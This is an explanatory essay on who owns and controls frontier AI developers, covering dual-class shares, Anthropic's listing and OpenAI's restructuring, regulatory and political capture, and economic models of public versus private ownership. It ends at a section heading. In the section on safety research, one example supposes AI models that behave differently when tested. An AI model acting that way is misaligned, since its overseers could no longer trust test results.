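# Who should own frontier AI developers: public, private and nonprofit control and the risk of capture

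## What it means to own a frontier AI developer

A frontier AI developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are few of them, and most are American: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, which now belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Mistral in France, DeepSeek in China and a government institute in Abu Dhabi build similar models, though not all of them keep up with the leaders. People use these models to write software, to look things up and, increasingly, to do the work of government offices, so it matters who decides what the models may do and who takes the profit.

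Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it first sold shares on the stock market in November 2026, the biggest such sale on record according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Governments have meanwhile begun to ask for a share. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, counts equity stakes, subsidies, government purchasing, export controls and security vetoes as early steps towards nationalising AI, and concludes that nationalisation has already begun. This uses the word very broadly, because a subsidy gives a government no power to appoint anyone, and a small shareholding may give it only a dividend. Separating the rights that ownership includes helps to show what a government or anybody else acquires in such a deal.

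### Control rights and income rights

Control rights are the power to appoint and dismiss a developer's directors and to decide what its contracts and the law leave open. Income rights are the claim on its profits and on the value of its shares. Somebody who owns a corner shop has both. In a large company, different people can easily hold the two kinds of rights, because control passes down a chain. Shareholders, or whoever else has the right, choose the board of directors. The board hires and can fire the chief executive, who runs the business.

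The phrase "leave open" is the important part of the first definition. A developer's contract with a chip supplier can fix prices and delivery dates years ahead, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should release a model that testing shows is good at breaking into computer systems. Control rights determine who makes that decision when it comes up.

Shareholders' voting power can differ from their share of the profits. Suppose a developer has issued 100 shares, each with the same claim on profits. The founder keeps 10 and outside investors buy 90. With one vote per share, the founder has a tenth of the profits and a tenth of the votes. If the founder's shares instead carry ten votes each, the founder casts 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, and can win every board election while collecting only a tenth of the profits. In general, a founder who holds a fraction *s* of the shares, with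 *k* votes on each, has *ks* / (*ks* + 1 − *s*) of the votes, which exceeds one half when *s* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). With ten-vote shares, the founder needs just over 9% of the shares for a majority.

SpaceX's ordinary shares carry one vote each and its class B shares carry ten. As the company prepared to list, Elon Musk held around 94% of the class B shares and controlled roughly 85% of all votes, according to Mint's *How SpaceX's IPO cements Elon Musk's grip on the company*. Google and Facebook also issued shares with extra votes before they listed. Anthropic has gone further, with a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but has no claim on profits, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

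Such arrangements used to be unusual. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share, against about 10% over the previous 45 years. Ritter also found that technology companies with several share classes beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This is weak evidence that founder control causes good results, since a founder who can dictate such terms probably has a company that investors already want.

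An investor can also have a claim on a company's profits without controlling it. Microsoft invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI from 2019 onwards and reportedly had a claim on roughly 49% of its profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*, while OpenAI's nonprofit parent kept formal control. States can hold the same kind of stake. MGX, an investment company backed by the Abu Dhabi government, joined OpenAI's funding round of November 2026, as Arab 48's *تمويل جديد لـ"أوبن إيه آي" بقيمة 11 مليار دولار* (2026) reported, but it appoints none of the directors. A golden share, by contrast, gives its holder, usually a government, a veto over certain decisions whatever its economic stake.

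### What "public" can mean

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "public". A state-owned developer is one that a government controls through majority shares, appointments or direct administration. A publicly owned developer is one that the state, or a separate public body or fund, holds on behalf of citizens. A publicly traded developer is a privately owned company whose shares private investors can buy on a stock exchange.

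Anthropic "went public" on 19 November 2026 only in the stock-market sense. Anyone with a brokerage account can now buy a share of its profits, but these buyers together cannot outvote the founders. Financial Express distinguished between owning a company and controlling its decisions. The term "public benefit corporation", which describes both Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company, can also mislead, because this legal form does not give any government or citizen ownership of the company. Such a company has private shareholders, but its directors must by law also weigh a stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit.

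State ownership and ownership for citizens overlap, but they differ in who votes the shares. A ministry that holds 60% of a developer can replace its board and also receives the income from the shares. A fund could hold the same shares, give up its votes and pay the dividends to residents, much as Alaska's Permanent Fund pays residents from investments linked to the state's resource wealth. Control would then stay with whoever held it before. Politicians could call either arrangement "public ownership of AI". Kalash favours a small stake that is passive, like the fund's, and much of what he fears from nationalisation concerns government control.

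### Independence and capture

Whether a developer is independent depends on the outsider and the decision in question. A developer is independent of an outsider over a given decision if the outsider can neither make the decision nor punish refusal so heavily that refusing is impractical. For example, a shareholder with no say over research may still be able to block a merger, and a government that never comments on a chatbot's answers may still decide whether the developer can export it.

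*Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report published by The Standard, describes how Anthropic has insulated itself from investor pressure. That description is accurate for shareholder votes but fits the company's finances less well. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's commitments to purchases and leases at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, so it can pay the first year's bill. The remaining $825 billion or so depends on revenue it has yet to earn and on lenders and investors who have yet to commit. Six technology companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, also bought $26 billion of its shares in a private sale alongside the listing, and companies of this kind supply the chips and data centres used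 for AI training. None of this shows that a supplier has dictated anything to Anthropic, but it does show that a company can be nearly immune to shareholder votes and still depend on outsiders it can't risk offending.

Political capture occurs when people in government use an organisation to keep themselves in power or serve private ends. A parliament that requires every developer to test its models for advice on making weapons reduces the developers' independence but does not capture them. A minister who gets a state-owned developer to make its chatbot play down a corruption case before an election has captured it. The purpose of some orders can be disputed, such as a demand that a model be politically "neutral". In those cases, the useful evidence is who gains from the order and whether it applies to everyone equally. Kalash draws a similar line. He wants rules on content and safety to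 come from general laws enforced by independent regulators and courts, and he does not want the state to use its influence as a shareholder in these matters.

Regulatory capture occurs when a public authority comes to serve the interests of the firms it is meant to oversee. A firm can cause this by lobbying, offering jobs to officials or making itself indispensable, and a government shareholding may make it more likely. Kalash warns that a state with shares in a developer may become less willing to investigate it, hold it liable for harm or break it up, and that a developer might give away 1, 2 or 5% of itself as a kind of political insurance. He reasons from incentives and gives no case in which a regulator was lenient with an AI company for this reason. The incentive is clear, though, because a successful antitrust case would reduce the value of the government's own shares.

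Private interests can also capture a developer if its managers have a duty to serve a purpose other than private gain, as they do in a charity or a public benefit corporation. Capture then means that founders or investors turn the developer away from that purpose. The term does not apply to a founder who runs an ordinary company for personal gain within the law, because ownership allows this.

### Accountability

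Accountability requires someone who can demand reasons for a decision and someone, often a different person, who can impose a consequence if the reasons are poor. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, call the first part answerability and insist that it is not accountability unless the explanation can lead to a correction, an institutional change or a penalty. They ask any developer that claims to have such controls for a named person who owns the decision, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop a system. Someone must have used that power or tested it under observation. Their paper is a proposal rather than a study of how developers behave, but its test is stricter than the usual one of whether a company publishes reports.

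Rosenbacke and colleagues also write that at most AI laboratories today an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything. This is largely fair as a description of decisions about training and releasing models, but less true of a developer's legal structure. OpenAI completed its October 2025 restructuring only after almost a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The attorneys general had this influence because state attorneys general supervise charities and a nonprofit controlled the company.

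Shareholders can also impose consequences, if the company's rules let them. At Tesla, an investor with nine shares sued over Musk's 2018 pay package and won a ruling that cancelled it, though an appeal court later restored it. SpaceX has made a similar suit very hard to bring. According to Mint, it uses a rule available under Texas law to block suits by shareholders who together hold less than 3% of the stock, and it requires arbitration in a form that rules out class actions. At the $1.77 trillion valuation of SpaceX's share offer, 3% is about $53 billion.

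Independence and accountability can conflict, because an arrangement that keeps out a hostile investor or a meddling minister also keeps out people with good grounds to intervene. Anthropic plans for its directors to serve staggered three-year terms, in three groups, once most of its founders have left and their special share has lapsed. Staggered terms protect a board from a quick takeover but also make it hard to replace quickly if it performs badly. Reuters notes that most large American companies have moved to yearly elections partly for that reason. Musk described a similar conflict in July 2025, when he said he wanted enough control of Tesla to steer it but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy". Mint reports that it is nearly impossible to fire him from SpaceX without his support.

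Independence and accountability do not always conflict. A judge takes no orders from ministers but still has to publish reasons for rulings, which a higher court can overturn. A developer could likewise be free of ministers' instructions but answer to courts, an independent regulator and a board that someone else appoints. Independence and accountability are hardest to combine when the body with the most power to punish a developer, usually its government, is also the one it most needs protection from.

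### Who holds which rights

The table gives the position in December 2026. The Technology Innovation Institute, which makes the Falcon models, stands for the Gulf's state developers.

| Developer | Legal form | Who appoints the board | Who has the income rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, unlisted | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The Foundation, Microsoft, SoftBank, staff and other investors |
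| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, listed | An independent trust elects four of seven directors; the founders' votes decide the rest | Shareholders, including the founders, Amazon and Google |
| Google DeepMind | Subsidiary of Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet, whose founders have about half the votes | Alphabet's shareholders |
| Meta | Listed company | Shareholders, with most votes in Mark Zuckerberg's hands | Shareholders |
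| xAI | Part of SpaceX, a listed company | Shareholders, with most votes in Elon Musk's hands | SpaceX's shareholders |
| Mistral | Private French company | Founders and investors | Founders, staff and investors |
| DeepSeek | Private Chinese company | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, as controlling shareholder | Liang and other shareholders |
| Technology Innovation Institute | Research institute of the Abu Dhabi government | The Abu Dhabi government | No private shareholders; the government funds it |

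The division of OpenAI's income rights has changed with each round of fundraising. After the restructuring of October 2025, the Foundation held 26%, Microsoft about 27%, and staff and other investors 47%, according to The American Bazaar. OpenAI has since sold more shares, which has probably reduced the Foundation's and Microsoft's stakes, and Arab 48 gives SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, almost 13% as of October 2026. The Foundation's interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, including $26.8 billion in rights to shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation appoints the entire board with rights to only about a quarter of the income, a wider gap between income and control than founders typically get from shares with ten votes each.

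You can't tell much about who controls a developer from its legal form alone. Meta and SpaceX have the same legal form as thousands of other listed companies, but at each of them one man can decide a board election. The column on boards also leaves out some kinds of power, such as government influence. DeepSeek is privately owned, but the Chinese government has many ways to direct private firms, and the American developers depend on the US government for contracts and permissions.

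Some people want public ownership of frontier AI developers because they think private owners will neglect harms that fall on outsiders. Others defend private ownership because they think politicians will use a developer they control for their own ends. A third group would give control to a nonprofit or a trust, which has no shareholders to enrich and doesn't have to win elections. These groups disagree partly about values, but also about facts that can be checked: whether governments leave the media they own alone, whether a model's answers favor its owner's interests, how far a state can steer a developer it does not own, and whether a nonprofit board can overrule founders and investors when a lot of money is at stake.

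## The case for public ownership: correcting market failures

Most arguments for government ownership of companies start from market failure, where private trade gives a worse result than is attainable. A government that owns the firm doesn't need a profit, so it can choose the better result. This is the public interest theory of state ownership, which economists also call Pigouvian after the Cambridge economist Arthur Pigou. In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou held that there is a prima facie case for public intervention wherever self-interest leads people to invest more or less in an industry than would best serve national income. But he warned against comparing real markets with an ideal government, because public authorities are prone to ignorance, pressure from organised groups and corruption. He thought specialist boards with long appointments could avoid much of this. By intervention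 he meant control of private firms as well as public management, so his argument doesn't by itself favour ownership.

Shleifer (1998), in *State versus Private Ownership*, recalls that in the 1940s Arthur Lewis wanted to nationalise land, telephones, insurance and the motor industry, and James Meade wanted the same for steel and chemicals. Even Henry Simons, a defender of free markets, thought the state should take over every industry where competition could not work. Maurice Allais proposed nationalising a few firms in each industry so that people could compare public and private ownership, an idea close to current proposals for a public AI developer.

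To apply the theory to AI, supporters have to show both that the market for frontier models fails and that public ownership of a developer corrects the failure better than a tax, liability or regulation.

### Harm to outsiders

Suppose a developer can release a model now or test it for three more months. Releasing now earns an extra $100 million but adds a 1% chance of an accident costing $20 billion, such as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. The expected harm is $200 million. If the developer would bear only a tenth of that, it would still gain $80 million on average by releasing early, while society as a whole would lose $100 million.

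Sitaraman and Pascal (2024), in *The National Security Case for Public AI*, argue that companies' incentives will push them to release models without enough testing. They would prefer that public employees be the first to handle a dangerous system, in a closed and classified facility. Glenn Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, replies in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that leading developers guard their facilities at least as closely as governments guard classified data centres, and that nobody he knows in the industry plans to release a superintelligent system without sufficient testing. His reply addresses the fear about the most extreme systems, but not the ordinary case in which a few more weeks of testing would cost a company money.

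In the example, a tax of $180 million on early release would make the developer bear the whole expected harm. To set that tax, the government would need to know the 1% risk and the $20 billion in damage, and nobody has good measurements of either. Under liability law, a court would set the sum after an accident, but the victims must trace the accident to the model, and a company with $5 billion can't pay $20 billion. Regulation could require the three months of testing, but its success depends on how well the regulator knows which tests matter. All of these tools are weakest when the harm is rare, huge and unfamiliar. A public owner would be just as uncertain about the risks, though it would have less to gain from ignoring a warning.

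### Economies of scale

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If training costs *F*, serving each user costs *c* and there are *n* users, the average cost per user is *F*/*n* + *c*. If training costs $10 billion, a developer with a billion users has to recover $10 of that from each, while a rival with 100 million users has to recover $100. The smaller rival will struggle to match the larger one's price, which is why such industries tend to end up with a few firms.

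Sitaraman and Pascal describe a supply chain that runs from chips to cloud computing, then to data and models, and finally to applications, with a monopoly or near-monopoly in chips. They expect a few dominant firms to raise prices and stifle competitors. Lockwood finds this hard to reconcile with one of the fiercest technology races private industry has seen. Some supporters of nationalisation agree with him that competition is fierce. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, regard the best models as nearly interchangeable commodities, with free rivals only a few months behind. They worry that prices will fall too low for developers to recover their training costs.

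Some supporters of public ownership think there is too little competition, while others in effect think there is too much for private developers to survive. The same cost structure can lead to both problems at different times. If competition pushes the price down to *c*, no developer recovers *F*, and once enough developers have gone bankrupt, the survivors can raise prices.

A simple tax doesn't help against a monopoly, because a monopolist already sells too little in order to keep its price up, and a tax on each sale would make it sell even less. Pigou noted in his chapter *Public Control of Monopoly* that fiscal measures stop being effective under monopoly. Price caps and rules on market structure suit the problem better. Sitaraman and Pascal propose some of these themselves, including a duty to serve all customers on equal terms and a ban on owning neighbouring stages of the supply chain,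 like the old American rule that kept railways from owning the coal companies whose goods they carried. Shleifer argues that once a government can describe a monopolist's product, it can regulate the price, and the 1940s case for owning the firm disappears. A regulator could easily set a price for each unit of text a model produces, but it would be harder to hold quality steady at that price when developers replace their models every few months.

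### Underpaid safety research

Safety research is partly a public good, because one developer's use of a finding doesn't stop others from using it. For example, a method for detecting whether a model behaves differently when tested might cost $80 million to develop and be worth $30 million to each of ten developers. Together they would gain $300 million, but no developer would pay for it alone, and each has a reason to wait for another to do so.

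Sitaraman and Pascal write that the private sector dramatically underinvests in AI safety, citing an April 2024 news report on a study that found little research on the subject. That is weak evidence for a claim about spending in late 2026. Lockwood argues that industry is already dealing with the problem, because worried former employees have founded safety-minded companies with private money. But founders who worry about safety may still spend too little on it. Schneier and Sanders say that OpenAI and Anthropic both began as such companies and that market incentives then co-opted them.

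A government can correct this failure with grants, without owning anything. The argument for ownership is that independent researchers need frontier models of their own to build, take apart and test. Lockwood considers a parallel public effort unaffordable, and says the government would still have to work with the companies to affect the safety of their proprietary models. A law that gave outside researchers access to private models would cost far less than training new ones, although the developers would lobby over its terms.

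### The claim from common knowledge

Another argument holds that AI companies built their products from things that belong to everybody, such as the writing of millions of people and taxpayer-funded science. Kim makes a version of this argument in *Why we need a TVA for AI*, naming publicly funded research, electricity infrastructure and tax incentives as foundations of the technology. He models his remedy on the Tennessee Valley Authority, the public body that the US government put in charge of a river's dams and power after Congress turned down an offer from Henry Ford.

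This is a claim about fairness. The complaint is that the wrong people get the money, so if the claim holds at all, it would hold even in a market that worked perfectly. It supports a payment, through income rights or a tax, but is no particular reason for the state to appoint a developer's directors. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a public stake in AI companies is a related proposal. Also, if the models rest on the knowledge of humanity, a dividend for American residents leaves out most of the people who contributed.

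### What ownership adds to a contract

Taxes, safety rules and contracts must all specify in advance what the developer has to do. If a government could specify everything it wanted, it could give the same instructions to a private firm or to its own staff, and ownership would make no difference. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models the case where it can't. The model concerns government contractors, but the paper notes that any regulation can be read as an incomplete contract, so the reasoning also applies to a regulated developer.

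In the model, a manager runs a facility that provides a service to the government. The manager can put effort *e* into cutting costs and effort *i* into improving quality. Cutting costs saves *c*(*e*) but lowers quality by *b*(*e*), without breaching the contract. Improving quality adds *β*(*i*), net of the improvement's own cost. Society's net gain is *c*(*e*) − *b*(*e*) + *β*(*i*) − *e* − *i*. Both the manager and the government can see these effects, but neither can prove them in court, so no contract can reward or forbid them.

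The facility's owner decides whether to adopt an idea. A private manager who owns it can adopt any cost cut and keep the whole saving, but has to negotiate with the government to be paid for better quality, and the two split that gain equally. A public manager needs the government's consent for both kinds of change, so they bargain over the saving minus the damage to quality. The government can also replace a public manager and still use part of the idea. If a share *λ* of the idea's value depends on that manager, the manager receives half of that share, *λ*/2. Public managers therefore take the damage to quality into account but have less reason to try anything new.

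Suppose a developer runs a model for public hospitals under a contract that cannot specify safety. The developer can save money by shortening its tests and employing fewer people to watch for dangerous behaviour. The following numbers are invented, with amounts of money in millions of dollars. Let *c*(*e*) = 20√*e*, *β*(*i*) = 20√*i* and *λ* = 0.8. Suppose also that every dollar saved destroys 90 cents' worth of safety, so *b*(*e*) = 18√*e*.

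Each extra dollar of effort on cost-cutting saves the private developer 10/√*e* dollars, so it stops at *e* = 100, where the saving falls to one dollar. The developer gets half the benefit of quality work, or 5/√*i* for each extra dollar of effort, so it stops at *i* = 25. The public manager gets 40% of the net gain from each kind of effort and chooses *e* = 0.16 and *i* = 16.

| $ million | Best attainable | Private owner | Public owner |
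|---|---|---|---|
| Effort on cutting costs | 1 | 100 | 0.16 |
| Costs saved | 20 | 200 | 8 |
| Safety lost | 18 | 180 | 7.2 |
| Effort on quality | 100 | 25 | 16 |
| Value of better quality | 200 | 100 | 80 |
| Net gain to society | 101 | −5 | 64.6 |

Under private ownership, the developer gains $125 million and the public loses $130 million. Public ownership does better but still falls well short of the best attainable result, because the public manager puts too little effort into improvements of any kind.

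Which form of ownership is better depends on how much safety is lost per dollar saved and how valuable innovation is. If each dollar saved reduces the value of safety by only 10 cents, private ownership yields $155 million and public ownership about $116 million. The two are equal at about 46 cents. Even at 90 cents, private ownership yields more if the best attainable gain from quality work rises from $100 million to more than $733 million, because the much better product then outweighs the lost safety.

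Hart and colleagues prove general conditions under which each form of ownership is better. Public ownership is better when the damage from cost cutting almost cancels the saving, provided that quality innovation matters little or public employees have about as much reason to innovate as private ones. Private ownership is better when the damage is small, or when there is little scope for cutting costs and public employees have weaker incentives.

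### Where frontier AI falls

Hart and colleagues apply their model to weapons making and the armed forces, which resemble frontier AI in different ways. They favour private weapons makers because design matters a great deal and a buyer can specify how a weapon must perform. They want governments to run the armed forces because no contract can cover every emergency and a private owner of nuclear weapons could threaten to withhold them. A government that suspects a general of treason can dismiss him early, but it would have to wait for a clear breach before dismissing a contractor. Frontier AI depends on invention, as weapons making does, and if its developers are right about the dangers, it also has some of the armed forces' potential for catastrophe.

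Shleifer, one of the model's three authors, later reduced the case for public ownership to four conditions that should hold together: large opportunities for cost cuts that harm aspects of quality that contracts don't specify, little need for innovation, weak competition and weak concern for reputation. AI plausibly meets the first condition. It fails the second, at least if faster progress is good for society, and much of the disagreement about what the model implies for AI is over whether it is. Some people who fear advanced AI think the pace itself is dangerous, and for them the public manager's weak incentive to innovate would be an advantage.

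Competition rewards AI developers more reliably for being useful than for protecting outsiders. Customers who notice poor quality can go elsewhere, which gives private schools and grocers a reason to improve. An AI developer's customers can tell whether its model writes good software, but they suffer little of the harm when somebody else uses it to attack a hospital.

The model makes two favourable assumptions about the government that may not hold. It assumes at first that officials serve the public. Hart and colleagues then relax this assumption by considering bribery, which makes politicians privatise too much, and patronage, which makes them privatise too little. The model also assumes that the government can see the damage a cost cut does. A public owner that couldn't tell an important safety test from a useless one would approve harmful cuts too, so the case for public ownership depends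 on the state having its own experts.

There is good evidence that private firms can meet the terms of a contract while providing worse quality in areas it doesn't cover. Knutsson and Tyrefors (2022), in *The Quality and Efficiency of Public and Private Firms*, studied ambulances in Stockholm, where dispatchers sent public and private crews to patients without regard to who owned the vehicle. Private crews reached patients 7% faster, and response times were covered by their contracts. But their patients were 1.4% more likely to die within three years, an outcome the contracts did not cover. This amounts to about 420 extra deaths a year. Private crews also left 32% more patients at home. Knutsson and Tyrefors attribute these results to cheaper staffing, with longer hours and less training. An AI developer's scores on published tests are much like the response times, because outsiders can measure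 them and the developer can improve them without making the model safer.

Evidence from one county's ambulances can't settle who should own AI developers. Knutsson and Tyrefors cite another study in which private nursing homes in Sweden had lower mortality than public ones, and suggest that the results may differ because of whether people can choose their provider. They also warn that their result may not hold where the quality of government is low.

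### Nationalising the developers

The boldest proposals would take over the leading companies. Schneier and Sanders would turn OpenAI and Anthropic into government agencies and split each in two. Congress would oversee the research side as it does the national laboratories. The computing side would operate like a water or electricity utility, with local or regional owners and strictly regulated prices. Schneier and Sanders expect this to produce models that carry no advertising and are trained only on properly licensed data, and to reduce waste on rival training runs. Others would go further and merge the leading developers into a single national project.

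Schneier and Sanders's proposal applies only if investors abandon the companies. That looked more likely when they wrote in August 2026 than it does after Anthropic's record share sale. The US Constitution requires the government to pay fair compensation for property it takes. Buying Anthropic might cost very little after a collapse, but at its November valuation of $2 trillion it would cost ten times the $200 billion they give for the federal research and development portfolio.

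A government would find it harder to acquire staff than shares. Schneier and Sanders want pay in line with the civil service and are content for anyone dissatisfied to leave. They also observe that a frontier model loses its value within months, so the government could lose the people who could build the next model to Google or Meta and be left with one that will soon be out of date. In the terms of Hart's model, *λ* is close to 1 for the best researchers, who are very hard to replace, and the government would have to share the gains with them to keep them.

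The national laboratories suggest a way round the pay problem. Lockwood points out that a contractor, UT-Battelle, runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Hiring a contractor lets the state own a laboratory without putting its researchers on the civil service pay scale, but the contract brings back the gaps that public ownership was meant to close.

### A public developer alongside private ones

Sitaraman and Pascal would leave the companies in private hands, regulate them like utilities and build a public alternative. The government would own data centres, train models on them and hire its own experts. They expect officials who can build a system themselves to be better judges of what contractors offer. They also expect the government to depend less on individuals such as Elon Musk, whose company's satellites Ukraine relied on in the war with Russia. And a public developer could work on veterans'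 benefits or poverty, where there is less money to be made.

The US government's AI efforts up to 2024 were small and often relied on private companies. The National AI Research Resource, a research programme, depended on computing donated by companies, and the Defense Department's AI platform ran on a private cloud. The budget request for the Energy Department's planned AI initiative was $455 million.

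Lockwood, who once worked for a contractor in government supercomputing, thinks the plan would fail mainly because of staffing. He says competitive salaries would exceed the president's, and good engineers dislike slow decisions and colleagues who can't be fired. He also worries that a public data centre's expensive chips would sit idle for days or weeks when Congress fails to pass a budget. These are one practitioner's opinions, and he admits he is not a policy expert. But he has first-hand experience of government computing, and his points about pay and budgets don't depend on his dislike of the proposal.

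Switzerland has tried something similar at a smaller scale. Its two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released a model called Apertus in September 2025. Public money paid for it, but academic institutions run the project rather than a ministry. They published the training data and methods along with the model, so outsiders can inspect much more of it than they can of ChatGPT or Claude. In its developers' own tests, the larger version was roughly level with Llama 3.1, a model of the same size that Meta had released in July 2024. That put Apertus more than a year behind a model anyone could already download, and further behind the frontier. Apertus is good evidence that a public body can build an open and usable model, but it doesn't show that one can keep up with the leading developers.

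### Paying for the frontier

Keeping up with private developers would be expensive even for the United States. The $69.8 billion that Anthropic must pay within a year, nearly all for computing, is about 35% of the federal research and development portfolio and more than 150 times the Energy Department's request. The comparison overstates the cost of training, because much of Anthropic's computing serves paying customers. A public developer could also recover some of its costs by charging for use, as a utility does. Most countries could not fund this alone. The American government could, but it would have to find the money again each year, through changes of president and Congress, while private developers kept raising the amount needed.

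A public developer could avoid most of this cost by staying a year or so behind the frontier. Whether that is enough depends on which market failure it is meant to correct. An older model can still give schools and public offices a cheap alternative if private developers raise their prices. Researchers can also use it for a good deal of safety work, though not to study dangers that appear only in the newest systems. But a public developer that stayed behind would do almost nothing about harm to outsiders, because private developers would still decide when to release their more capable models.

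## The case for private ownership: public choice theory

The case for public ownership assumes that officials would use a developer for the public's benefit. Public choice theory instead assumes that politicians, civil servants and voters mostly pursue their own interests, much as economists assume buyers and sellers do. It predicts that politicians will run a state-owned firm for votes and favours. If so, private ownership may be the better choice even where the market fails.

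### Voters, interests and officials

Suppose a state-owned AI developer wastes $1.5 billion a year on staff and contracts it doesn't need. Spread over 150 million taxpayers, that is $10 each. A voter who spent an evening reading the accounts might find the waste and vote against the government, but one vote has perhaps a one in ten million chance of deciding a national election, so the voter's expected gain is a ten-thousandth of a cent. Anthony Downs concluded in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that most voters have good reason to stay ignorant of most of what governments do.

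If 5,000 employees and suppliers share the $1.5 billion, each gets $300,000 a year, which gives them a strong reason to pay attention. They are also few enough to organise. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson pointed out that members of a group benefit from a campaign whether or not they help pay for it. Large groups therefore often fail to mount one, while small groups whose members each have a lot at stake can do so more easily.

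Politicians need votes, donations and volunteers, which organised groups can supply. A politician who protects the wasteful contracts gains 5,000 committed supporters and loses hardly anyone. Senior officials may also have reasons to go along. William Niskanen argued in 1971 that the heads of public agencies seek larger budgets, because pay, staff and prestige tend to grow with them, and that legislatures usually know less than the agency about what its work costs. The claim that officials seek larger budgets is the weakest part of the theory, since an official on a fixed salary may prefer a small, interesting office to a large one. But the prediction about waste depends mostly on how voters, organised groups and politicians behave.

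### What politicians do with a firm they control

Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms* (1994), turn this reasoning into a model of bargaining between a politician and a firm's manager. The politician wants the firm to employ people it doesn't need, because they or their union will support the government. Let *W* be the firm's spending on these jobs and *B*(*W*) the value of the support to the politician. The politician can also give the firm a subsidy at a net cost to the Treasury of *T*. The subsidy causes the politician political trouble, *C*(*T*), which is generally less than *T* because the money is the public's. The firm would earn profits of *π* without the unneeded workers, and a fraction *α* of its profits belongs to the manager and private shareholders. The politician tries to maximize *B*(*W*) − *C*(*T*), and the manager tries to maximize *απ* + *T* − *W*.

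A politician who controls hiring can add jobs until the manager and private shareholders have nothing left, so *T* = *W* − *απ*. The politician stops when another dollar spent on jobs gains no more support than the extra subsidy loses. A manager who controls hiring can refuse to add jobs, so the politician has to pay for them with subsidies.

The following numbers are invented, in millions of dollars, with *B*(*W*) = 20√*W*, *C*(*T*) = *T*²/1600 and *π* = 300. They leave out bribes.

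| Who controls hiring | Who owns the profits | Spent on unneeded jobs | Net cost to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician | Treasury | 400 | 400 |
| Politician | Private shareholders | 621 | 321 |
| Manager, with no limit on subsidies | Either | 252 | 504 |
| Manager, where voters won't accept subsidies to a rich firm | Private shareholders | 0 | 0 |

Selling the profits to private investors while politicians keep control makes the waste worse, because politicians can then spend the shareholders' $300 million as well as the Treasury's money. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that a heavily regulated private firm can be less efficient than a state-owned one. Giving managers control reduces the number of unneeded jobs but raises the subsidy. The waste disappears only if the firm is also profitable and privately owned, since openly subsidizing rich owners would cause a scandal. A private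 developer that was losing money could still trade unneeded jobs for subsidies.

If bribes worked as reliably as contracts, ownership would affect only the size of the bribe. The politician and the manager would agree on whatever gave them the most in total, which in the example is $100 million of unneeded jobs and an $800 million subsidy. In practice, no court enforces a corrupt bargain, and a politician who has taken a bribe can ask for more.

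Shleifer and Vishny give many examples of the behaviour they model. The Italian state steel company ILVA had a plant near Naples that employed people but never produced anything. Crédit Lyonnais, a French state bank, lost billions on dubious loans to friends of the Socialist Party. American municipal agencies typically employed 20 to 30% more people than private contractors for the same output. Shleifer and Vishny also dispute the claim that a public owner takes better care of outsiders, noting that state firms in Russia, Romania and East Germany were among the worst polluters. This is a reason to doubt that a state-owned developer would be careful about harm, though none of those governments faced free elections during the period when the firms did most of their polluting.

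A World Bank review, *Public versus Private Ownership*, found the theory more ambiguous than the empirical studies about the merits of private ownership. Most of the evidence comes from industries such as airlines, steel and telephones, where researchers can compare costs and output. It is less informative about a product whose main danger is a rare accident. In a 1998 essay, Shleifer treats politicians' pursuit of votes and private income as a reason to prefer private ownership, in addition to private owners' stronger incentive to innovate.

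### Losses without closure

The subsidies in the model are an example of what the Hungarian economist János Kornai called a soft budget constraint, in which a firm expects to be rescued. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021), the economist Gérard Roland explains that loss-making state firms under socialism never shut down. Their managers therefore kept demanding more supplies and barely responded to prices, which caused shortages throughout the economy.

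Expecting a rescue changes a developer's decisions before any rescue takes place. Suppose a developer can spend $10 billion on a training run with a 30% chance of producing a model worth $20 billion, and otherwise produces nothing. The run loses $4 billion on average, so a private developer spending its own money should decline. If the Treasury will cover the $10 billion whenever the run fails, the developer has a 30% chance of gaining $10 billion and no chance of a loss. It will go ahead, and the public will lose $7 billion on average. A minister who had announced a national AI programme would find it hard to refuse the money, because closing the developer would mean admitting failure.

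Private developers can have soft budgets too, if they become too important for a government to let them fail. HR NEWS (2026) reported in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* that progressives in the House of Representatives introduced a resolution on 29 October 2026 against bailing out AI companies if the boom collapses. Nobody had formally proposed a bailout. But private ownership only hardens a developer's budget if investors believe that the government won't rescue it. The more the economy and the armed forces depend on a few developers, the less reason investors have to believe this.

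### When the firm produces information

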